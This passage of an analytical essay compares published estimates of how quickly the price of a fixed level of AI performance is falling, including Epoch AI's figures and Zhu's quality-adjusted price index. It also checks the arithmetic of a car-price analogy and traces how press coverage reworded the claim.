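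This table applies the same method to the published figures, using all models instead of closed ones. Multiplying the factors in each column gives the total.

| Source of the yearly decline | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller markups | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

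Algorithms improved at nearly the same pace on both tests. Prices fell faster on the mathematics test almost entirely because of the factor attributed to markups, but that factor also includes any other difference between open and closed models.

The hardware figure may be slightly too high. The paper assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing drops 30% a year, which means dividing the cost by 1.43. But according to the title of the Epoch page it cites, performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. Using 1.3, algorithms would account for about a 3.5-fold decline a year.

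Algorithmic improvements alone give a log rate of about 1.2, so AI would still rank first if chips had stopped getting cheaper and markups had stayed the same. But the estimate is uncertain, and the low end of the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is 1.5-fold, about the same as for computing.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.2-fold estimate and gives another reason why raw price declines are larger. Developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model for longer. The paper cites an estimate that cutting the computing needed for inference tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much computing for training. Epoch's figure excludes training costs, so it includes the savings on inference but not the extra spending on training.

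*The Price of Progress* finds that, even as a fixed score gets cheaper, the cost of running the top model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. AI would come last in a ranking based on the price of the best available performance.

### Zhu's index of posted prices

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to build a quality-adjusted price index, which corrects prices for changes in product quality. Statistical agencies use such indices to separate real growth from price changes. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and weighted input and output prices three to one.

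To measure quality, Zhu put 782 models on a single scale using 4,605 benchmark scores. The equation is:

logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because Zhu estimated all three from the full set of scores, two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, each with scores from both older and newer models, keep the scale consistent over time.

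The simplest index uses the matched-model method, which tracks each listing's price from month to month and ignores quality. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index. It puts AI's price decline at a log rate of 0.07 a year, which would place AI fourth, behind batteries. But a new model has no earlier price to compare with, so the index doesn't change when a much better model is released at the same price as an older one.

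Zhu's main index is hedonic, meaning that it uses the prices of models on sale at the same time to estimate what extra capability is worth. The monthly change in the index is:

change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The coefficient β measures how much price increases with a model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale became much more capable, and Zhu values that gain at 0.58 a year. Subtracting it gives 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, a fall of about 40%, or 1.7-fold, each year.

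A log rate of 0.51 ranks AI second, behind sequencing and ahead of computing. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 (slower than batteries) to 0.89 (faster than sequencing), so the index is too imprecise to determine AI's rank.

An earlier version of the paper, from August 2026, reported that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold, which would have kept AI in first place. That version included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. For the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. Zhu concluded that August's drop came from the change of source and ended the revised index in July.

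Moving the start date also affects the ranking. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half the total decline, because important new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data then. Starting the index in February 2025 leaves out the first of those drops and gives a log rate of 0.43, the same as computing's. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu compares the result with an OECD price index that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That is a log rate of 0.88, which would rank first, but the index covers an earlier period and also includes image, audio and video models.

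### What happens without suspect benchmarks

Zhu also tested the anchor benchmarks for signs of contamination. If models released in 2025, for example, do better on one benchmark than their other scores predict, they may have seen its questions during training. On six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way, performance relative to other scores differed by release year. This evidence is indirect because models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu could not make a more direct comparison, between models from before and after a benchmark's publication, for seven of the ten anchors because they are older than nearly all the models.

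Leaving out the six suspect benchmarks makes AI's price decline slower. How much slower depends on how Zhu treats errors in the capability estimates, so the paper reports three versions:

| Treatment of capability estimates | Log rate with all ten anchors | Log rate without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 plausible values for each model (main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Pull uncertain estimates toward the average for similar models | 0.75 | 0.35 |
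| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

With all ten anchors, AI ranks second under the main method and first under the other two. Without the six suspect anchors, it ranks third under all three methods, behind sequencing and computing. Zhu's August version gave a single figure of 0.49 for the effect of leaving those six out. In the revision, the effect is 0.17 under the main method, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.40 and 0.51 under the other two.

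Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination barely changes the measured gain in capability or the order of the models. It does change the spacing between them, and with it the price of extra capability. If the estimates are exact, a model one standard deviation more capable typically costs 2.7 times as much on the full scale but only 1.6 times as much without the suspect benchmarks, so the same improvement counts as a smaller price cut when they are removed.

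The slower rates remain unproven. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct, and the list of suspect benchmarks comes from the paper's own test. The 95% intervals without those benchmarks are wide, with upper ends between 0.71 and 0.79, so AI could still rank first.

Contamination affects Epoch's measure differently. If developers train a cheap model on the answers to a benchmark, it can reach a fixed score without matching the ability of the older, more expensive model, and the price of that score appears to collapse. But Epoch also found a 7- to 10-fold yearly decline on game puzzles, which are much harder to contaminate. Even subtracting Zhu's largest shift, 0.51, from Epoch's overall log rate would leave about 2.0, three times the rate for sequencing. (The methods are too different for this to be more than an illustration.)

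### The cost of a completed task

Zhu has since withdrawn another finding from the August version, that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. This would have been a serious challenge to Epoch's figure, which is meant to include those extra tokens.

The token counts were the problem because Artificial Analysis measured how many tokens each model needed for a fixed set of tasks only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to all earlier months. Of the three versions of the per-task index, the main one falls by 0.48 a year and the others rise by 0.31 and 0.79, each with an interval that includes zero. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026, so Zhu says it can't test Epoch's result.

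In an August 2026 CatalystNeuro blog post, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, Benjamin Dichter used Artificial Analysis's cost-per-task data and found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. That decline is faster than Epoch's average.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) accounts for failed attempts by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance of success. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 4 cents per correct answer. According to *The Price of Progress*, this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024. Either rate would rank AI first.

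Counting failed attempts answers part of Mira's objection to Epoch's figure, but none of the estimates includes a person's time for checking the work.

### Why Zhu and Epoch get such different results

Epoch's log rate is five times Zhu's. Only a small part of the gap arises because Epoch follows the cheapest option, while Zhu's index averages over all listings, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token fell by 0.46 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 0.84 among those above the 75th percentile. Even the faster rate closes only about a sixth of the gap.

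The unit probably matters more. Suppose an older model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and a newer one needs 500, both at $4 per million tokens. The price of the solution has fallen 20-fold, from 4 cents to 0.2 cents, but the price of a token hasn't changed. Zhu's hedonic index adjusts for the newer model's greater capability, but only at the market rate. Under the main method, one standard deviation of capability typically raises the token price by only about 75%. A new model that is one standard deviation more capable at the same token price therefore counts as a 43% price cut, however many tokens it saves.

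The two studies also track different levels of ability. Zhu combines 64 benchmarks and includes models far below the state of the art. Epoch's average includes scores that models first reached during the period, and the price of reaching those scores falls fastest.

The choice of period can't explain most of the difference. Zhu's main index begins in January 2025, after the lowest price for matching GPT-4's science score had fallen about 300-fold. It ends in July 2026, so it may miss some of that year's sharp price drop on FrontierMath. But Zhu's versions that start in February or July 2024 show even slower declines, between 0.23 and 0.31 a year.

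Zhu's index also gives unused listings as much weight as popular ones. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. A simpler hedonic index for this group fell by 1.94 a year without weights and by 3.07 when popular models counted for more. Both rates put AI first in the ranking. The sample is small and covers a single year, but it suggests that the full index understates the price decline for the models people choose.

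Zhu's approach follows typical costs instead of the lowest price, which makes it closer to the older records. Epoch prices a finished result, which is closer to how the sequencing record works. The fairest comparison would use what customers paid per completed task, adjusted for quality, but nobody has published such a series.

### AI's rank under each estimate

The table ranks AI among Epoch's five technologies, using the long-run average log rates of the other four. The ranks use central estimates, and several intervals are wide enough to change the ranks.

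| Estimate | Yearly fall | Log rate | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, cost of a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.55 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, token prices to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 2.2–6.8 | 1 |
| *Densing Law of LLMs*, if density translated directly into price | 11- to 12-fold | 2.4–2.5 | 1 |
| CatalystNeuro, cost per task | about 30-fold | 3.4 | 1 |
| *Cost-of-Pass*, cost per correct answer | 3.2- to 24.5-fold | 1.2–3.2 | 1 |
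| *The Price of Progress*, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6–2.3 | 1 |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms alone | about 3-fold | about 1.2 | 1 |
| *The Price of Progress*, lowest GPQA Diamond scores | 1.7-fold | 0.53 | 2 |
| Zhu, popular models weighted more, 2025 | 22-fold | 3.07 | 1 |
| Zhu, alternative treatments, all anchors | 2.1- to 2.4-fold | 0.75–0.89 | 1 |
| Zhu, main index | 1.7-fold | 0.51 | 2 |
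| Zhu, without suspect benchmarks | 1.4- to 1.5-fold | 0.34–0.38 | 3 |
| Zhu, matched models | 1.07-fold | 0.07 | 4 |

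## The car-price analogy and the press coverage

Roodman and Bye begin their summary by comparing the fall in AI prices to a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years. A few paragraphs later, the same car drops to $69 in only a year and a half. The $296 comes from Epoch's average for all five benchmarks, and the $69 comes from two OpenAI models and one test score.

### Where the two prices come from

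The two-year price applies the 13-fold yearly fall twice:

$50,000 ÷ 13² = $50,000 ÷ 169 ≈ $296

Eight quarterly falls of 47% would give about $311 instead. Only rounding separates the two.

Roodman and Bye get the $69 car price by comparing the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with two models. OpenAI's o3 cost an average of 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna cost 0.04 cents. Those rounded prices differ by a factor of 750, so Epoch's factor of 725 must come from the unrounded prices. Dividing the $50,000 car price by 725 gives $69.

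At Epoch's average rate, a price falls about 47-fold in eighteen months (13^1.5), so the car would still cost about $1,070, some 15 times the price in the example. The gap is this large because the difference in rates compounds over eighteen months. From o3 to Luna, the price fell at a log rate of about 4.4 a year (ln 725 ÷ 1.5), only 1.7 times the average of 2.55.

The price drop is steep partly because the score was new when o3 reached it, and the cost of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new. At Epoch's rate for newly reached scores, 75-fold a year, the car would cost $77. But Epoch found that this rate slows within two years. If the logarithm of the rate falls steadily over that time, reaching a new score becomes about 137 times cheaper in the first eighteen months, and the car would cost $365. Both prices are higher than $69, so the analogy's price is low even for a newly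 reached score.

The table applies other rates from Epoch's comparison to the same car. All the prices are calculations from the published, rounded figures.

| Rate of decline | Price of a $50,000 car after 18 months |
|---|---|
| AI, from o3 to Luna | $69 |
| AI, newly reached score, no slowdown | $77 |
| AI, newly reached score, with slowdown | $365 |
| AI, Epoch's average | $1,070 |
| AI, score first reached two years earlier | $4,900 |
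| DNA sequencing | $19,000 |
| Computing | $26,000 |
| Lithium batteries | $40,000 |
| Electricity | $47,000 |

Roodman and Bye used the most extreme AI rate for the more vivid of their two examples. Any of the AI rates would have made their point, since even at the slowest, the car would cost about a quarter of what it would if its price had fallen as fast as that of DNA sequencing.

The table uses long-run average rates for the four older technologies. If the car's price fell as fast as sequencing costs did in their fastest eighteen months, the car would cost about $1,090, almost the same as at AI's average rate.

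Other estimates of AI's price decline give very different prices for the car. It would cost about $4,100 at the rate that *The Price of Progress* found for GPQA Diamond, and about $23,000 at the rate in Zhu's main index of posted token prices.

Dollar prices also make the slow declines hard to tell apart. The battery car and the electricity car differ by only $7,000, although battery prices fell three times as fast as electricity prices.

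### When the fall began and ended

Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on January 31, 2025. That is apparently the release date of o3-mini, a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released the full model in April 2025. Tabarrok and TechSpot both repeat the January date.

Epoch therefore seems to have the wrong date or the wrong model, and the cost suggests that the date is wrong. At launch, OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for o3 and $4.40 for o3-mini. Thirty cents would have bought 7,500 tokens from o3 or 68,000 from o3-mini, and 68,000 is extremely long for an answer to one multiple-choice question. If the model was o3, the price fell 725-fold in about fifteen months instead of eighteen. The yearly rate would then be nearly 200-fold instead of about 80-fold, so Epoch's date would understate how fast the price fell.

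The other end of the comparison depends on OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Luna's launch prices on July 9, 2026, as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI announced the cut three weeks later in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* gives the new prices as $0.20 and $1.20.

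Epoch's figure of 0.04 cents a question is almost certainly based on the lower prices. If a question and its four possible answers take up 250 tokens, reading them at the launch prices would cost 0.025 cents. The remaining 0.015 cents would cover only 25 tokens of output, or about 19 words, so Luna would have had to answer most of a set of PhD-level questions correctly with almost no working. At the reduced prices, the remainder would cover about 290 tokens, enough for a short line of reasoning. The 250 tokens are an assumption, but a somewhat different number wouldn't change the conclusion. The timing fits too, since OpenAI cut the price one day short of eighteen months after January 31, 2025.

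Without the cut, the car would cost about $345, close to the $365 that Epoch's pattern for new scores implies. The cut therefore explains why the example is so extreme.

OpenAI presented the lower price as the result of greater efficiency. A notice on its community forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, lists two gains that came from having GPT-5.6 improve its own software. Serving costs fell by 20%, and token generation became more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, they reduce costs by about 30% in all:

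0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70

That is more than enough to cover the 20% price cut for Terra, the middle model in the GPT-5.6 family, but not the 80% cut for Luna. OpenAI must have had other savings on Luna, accepted a lower profit margin, or both. If Luna's costs fell by 30% and its price by 80%, the ratio of price to cost fell 3.5-fold.

### How buying AI differs from buying a car

A dealer who cuts the price of a car is still selling the same car, but OpenAI never sold o3's answers for 0.04 cents. A customer gets that price by switching to Luna, which can require rewriting instructions and retesting the results. Companies that stay with an old model miss most of the price decline.

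The $69 also buys last year's performance. In car terms, a 2025 model is now almost free, while the new top model costs as much as ever. OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra in July 2026 but kept Sol, the most capable of the three, at its launch prices of $5 and $30 per million tokens. Sol's tokens went from five times the price of Luna's to 25 times. OpenAI also began selling a faster version of Sol at twice the standard price.

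Mid-range prices had hardly changed either. According to Tom's Hardware, GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2026. The newer Terra came out in July at the same prices, so customers who switched paid no less per token until the price cut three weeks later.

Anthropic charged even more for its best model, Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that Sol cost $1.04 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, about a third as much as Fable 5. These prices are from one moment, so they don't show a trend, but they fit the rising cost of top models in *The Price of Progress*.

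Demand for cars and for AI also responds differently to lower prices. A household that can buy a car for $69 will probably not buy 700 of them, but a company that can buy answers for 0.04 cents may well buy far more than before. Huxiu expects total spending on computing to grow for this reason. The essay gives the example of AI agents, programs that can call a model hundreds of times to pursue a single goal, while a person can type only so many questions in a day. When greater efficiency leads to more total use, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

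The amounts of money also differ greatly. Cutting the price of a car from $50,000 to $69 would change what most families could afford. When the price of answering a question falls from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, someone with one question saves about 30 cents. The drop matters to someone with a million questions, whose bill falls from $300,000 to $400.

### What the coverage kept and dropped

The car analogy did not spread widely. Tabarrok, Huxiu and the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) wrote about the report before Roodman and Bye published the analogy on September 28, and all three cited the 725-fold fall without comparing it to car prices. Three days after the summary came out, TechSpot explained the case in dollars per question. Martindale doesn't mention the car in his headline or the line beneath it.

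Tabarrok's post, from the morning of September 23, is a few sentences long. He kept the 47% figure, the 13-fold fall and the o3 example, but left out Epoch's multiples and caveats.

Of the early pieces, 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026) ("AI intelligence enters an era of big price cuts") kept the most detail from Epoch's comparison. Posted on September 24 on the self-publishing platform of the news site ifeng, it reports all four multiples and the faster decline for new abilities. It also includes two of Epoch's warnings, that developers may have trained some models for the benchmarks and that three years of data are too few to describe every trend precisely. The article opens by contrasting the falling price of AI's output with the rising cost of the chips, power, data centers and electricians needed to produce it, which Roodman and Bye don't do.

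Huxiu published its essay a day later. It covers Epoch's method of measuring costs, and the gap between test scores and useful work, in more detail than the others do, but it gives no multiples. Its title compares the falling price of thought with that of electricity, and without the multiples readers don't learn that electricity had the slowest decline in Epoch's comparison. Huxiu's comparison is about how people use a cheap resource. Factories gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they rearranged their machines around electric power.

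The Russian technology site 3DNews wrote that costs had fallen by a factor of hundreds of thousands over five years. That matches Epoch's rate of 13-fold a year, which compounds to about 371,000-fold over five years. A fall that large would reduce the price of a $50,000 car to 13 cents. However, Epoch has only coarse evidence for the two early years included in the total.

TechSpot's October 1 article was the most careful of the English-language pieces. Jacobs reported when the computing and electricity records end and how unevenly costs fell on some benchmarks, and she qualified the ranking with "at least under Epoch AI's measurement". The headline goes further, suggesting that the price decline could reshape the entire software market, which Epoch's data on benchmark costs can't show.

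Some of the coverage also changed the rounding slightly. TechSpot gives the quarterly fall as nearly 50%. On the French site Developpez.com, the introduction to *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* ("At equal performance, the cost of AI is falling faster") gives about 50% a quarter alongside a 13-fold yearly fall, but a fall of 50% a quarter is 16-fold a year. After eighteen months, that rate would bring the price of the car to about $780 instead of $1,070.

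### From "seems to be" to "in history"

The press does not seem to have exaggerated a cautious claim by Epoch. The strongest wording appeared the day after the report came out, in Tabarrok's post, where a bulleted passage apparently quoted from Epoch says that AI's price is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology "in history". The milder "seems to be" came five days later, in the text of Roodman and Bye's summary.

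Epoch then returned to the stronger claim in the opening list of the October 8 newsletter, where Stewart again writes "in history". Further down, in the paragraph about the report, he limits the claim to technologies that the researchers "compare against".

爱范儿 wrote that the decline in AI costs *may* exceed that of any general-purpose technology in human history, which is more cautious than the passage Tabarrok quoted. The introduction on Developpez.com goes further than Epoch by comparing AI with any earlier technology, transformative or not. That would include optimization software, whose cost decline over long periods is probably the closest to AI's.

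By November the claim was circulating without any numbers. On the Investment Watch Blog, Mark (2026) reposted an item from a Reddit forum for economic charts under the headline *AI costs are declining faster than those of previous transformative technologies*, which does not specify the technologies, rates or years.

The table lists the versions in order. The last column shows which of Epoch's four multiples each one includes.

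| Date in 2026 | Source | What AI's price is falling faster than | Multiples included |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | Tabarrok | Any other transformative technology in history | None |
| September 24 | 爱范儿 | Possibly any general-purpose technology in history | All four |
| September 25 | Huxiu | No ranking | None |
| September 28 | Roodman and Bye, title | Any other transformative technology | None |
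| September 28 | Roodman and Bye, text | The same, with "seems to be" | All four |
| September 30 | Martindale, headline | Moore's law, computing, DNA sequencing and lithium batteries | None |
| October 1 | TechSpot | Lithium batteries, DNA sequencing and computing | DNA sequencing and batteries |
| October 8 | Stewart, opening list | Any other transformative technology in history | None |
| October 8 | Stewart, later paragraph | The transformative technologies compared | DNA sequencing and batteries |
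| November 11 | Mark, headline | Previous transformative technologies | None |

### Moore's law and an earlier comparison by Sam Altman

The Developpez.com headline, like Martindale's, mentions Moore's law, a convenient yardstick because many readers already know it. The French headline says that AI's cost is falling faster than Moore's law predicts and "even" faster than the cost of lithium batteries or DNA sequencing. The "even" makes sense for sequencing, but it is odd for batteries, whose prices fell much more slowly than the price of a transistor would under Moore's law.

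Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar comparison in a February 2025 blog post called *Three Observations*. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and compared this with Moore's law, which he described as a doubling every eighteen months. Epoch's method compares log rates, which here are 2.3 and 0.46 a year, so Altman's rate for AI is five times his rate for Moore's law. His AI rate is fairly close to the one Epoch measured a year and a half later.

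Altman, too, combined an average rate with a more dramatic example. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At the average rate of tenfold a year, it would have fallen only about 22-fold in those sixteen months.

The example also seems to involve the wrong model. In Epoch's 2025 list of token prices, GPT-4 costs $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o costs $7.50, a fivefold fall. A 150-fold fall fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. Altman's error is more serious than the confusion over o3's release date because it changes the size of the fall, not just the time it took.

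Other writers have repeated the comparison. *Moore's Law*, a web page that lists Altman's post among its sources, puts AI's progress at roughly ten times the pace of Moore's law. Its illustration is a query that cost a dollar eighteen months ago and now costs a cent. The same drop would cut the price of a $50,000 car to $500, which is between Epoch's average and its o3 example.

### What commentators concluded about pricing power

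Most of the coverage treats falling prices as bad news for the companies that sell AI. TechSpot expects developers to find it harder to charge more than their competitors without losing customers. Developpez.com says in its headline that the decline threatens the industry's margins. Martindale argues in his subheading that vendor loyalty and subscription schemes have limited appeal when prices fall so fast.

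A simple calculation supports Martindale's point. Suppose a company signs a one-year contract and pays $1,000 a month for a fixed level of AI performance. If the market price falls 13-fold over the year, the same performance costs about $77 a month by the end. The company pays $12,000 in total, while one that always bought at the market price would pay about $4,300. But this assumes that the customer wants the same performance all year. Many subscriptions give access to new models as they come out, so their customers get better answers instead of a lower bill.

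爱范儿 concludes that companies have less and less time to charge a high price for a new ability before rivals catch up. A company can either build a model so far ahead that customers accept a high price, or sell established abilities more cheaply than anyone else. A model in between may score well and still be forgotten within months. Both 爱范儿 and Huxiu expect more of the profit to come from what customers need alongside the model, such as good data, reliable checking and software that fits their work.

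The Swiss business school IMD published the article *AI keeps getting cheaper* before Epoch's report. It attributes the pressure on prices to competition from open-weight models, increasingly those from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Tabarrok reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' models are getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. On this view, OpenAI can serve its older markets cheaply itself and doesn't have to give them up to open models.

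Epoch's cost frontier can't settle the disagreement, because it falls whether a leading company becomes more efficient or a competitor forces it to accept less profit. Tabarrok's example fits both accounts. OpenAI made both o3 and Luna, which supports his view, and it reported real efficiency gains. But those gains were too small to explain Luna's 80% price cut, which 张 attributes to competition.

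Prices for the best models are better evidence of pricing power, because the leading companies depend on charging more for new abilities. In the Artificial Analysis results reported by The Decoder in July 2026, Fable 5 scored 60 points and Sol scored 59, yet Fable 5 cost about three times as much per task. A single index may not measure everything customers care about, and list prices don't show how much each company sold. Even so, Anthropic was still asking a large premium for a model with a very close competitor, when the price of matching o3 had fallen to almost nothing.
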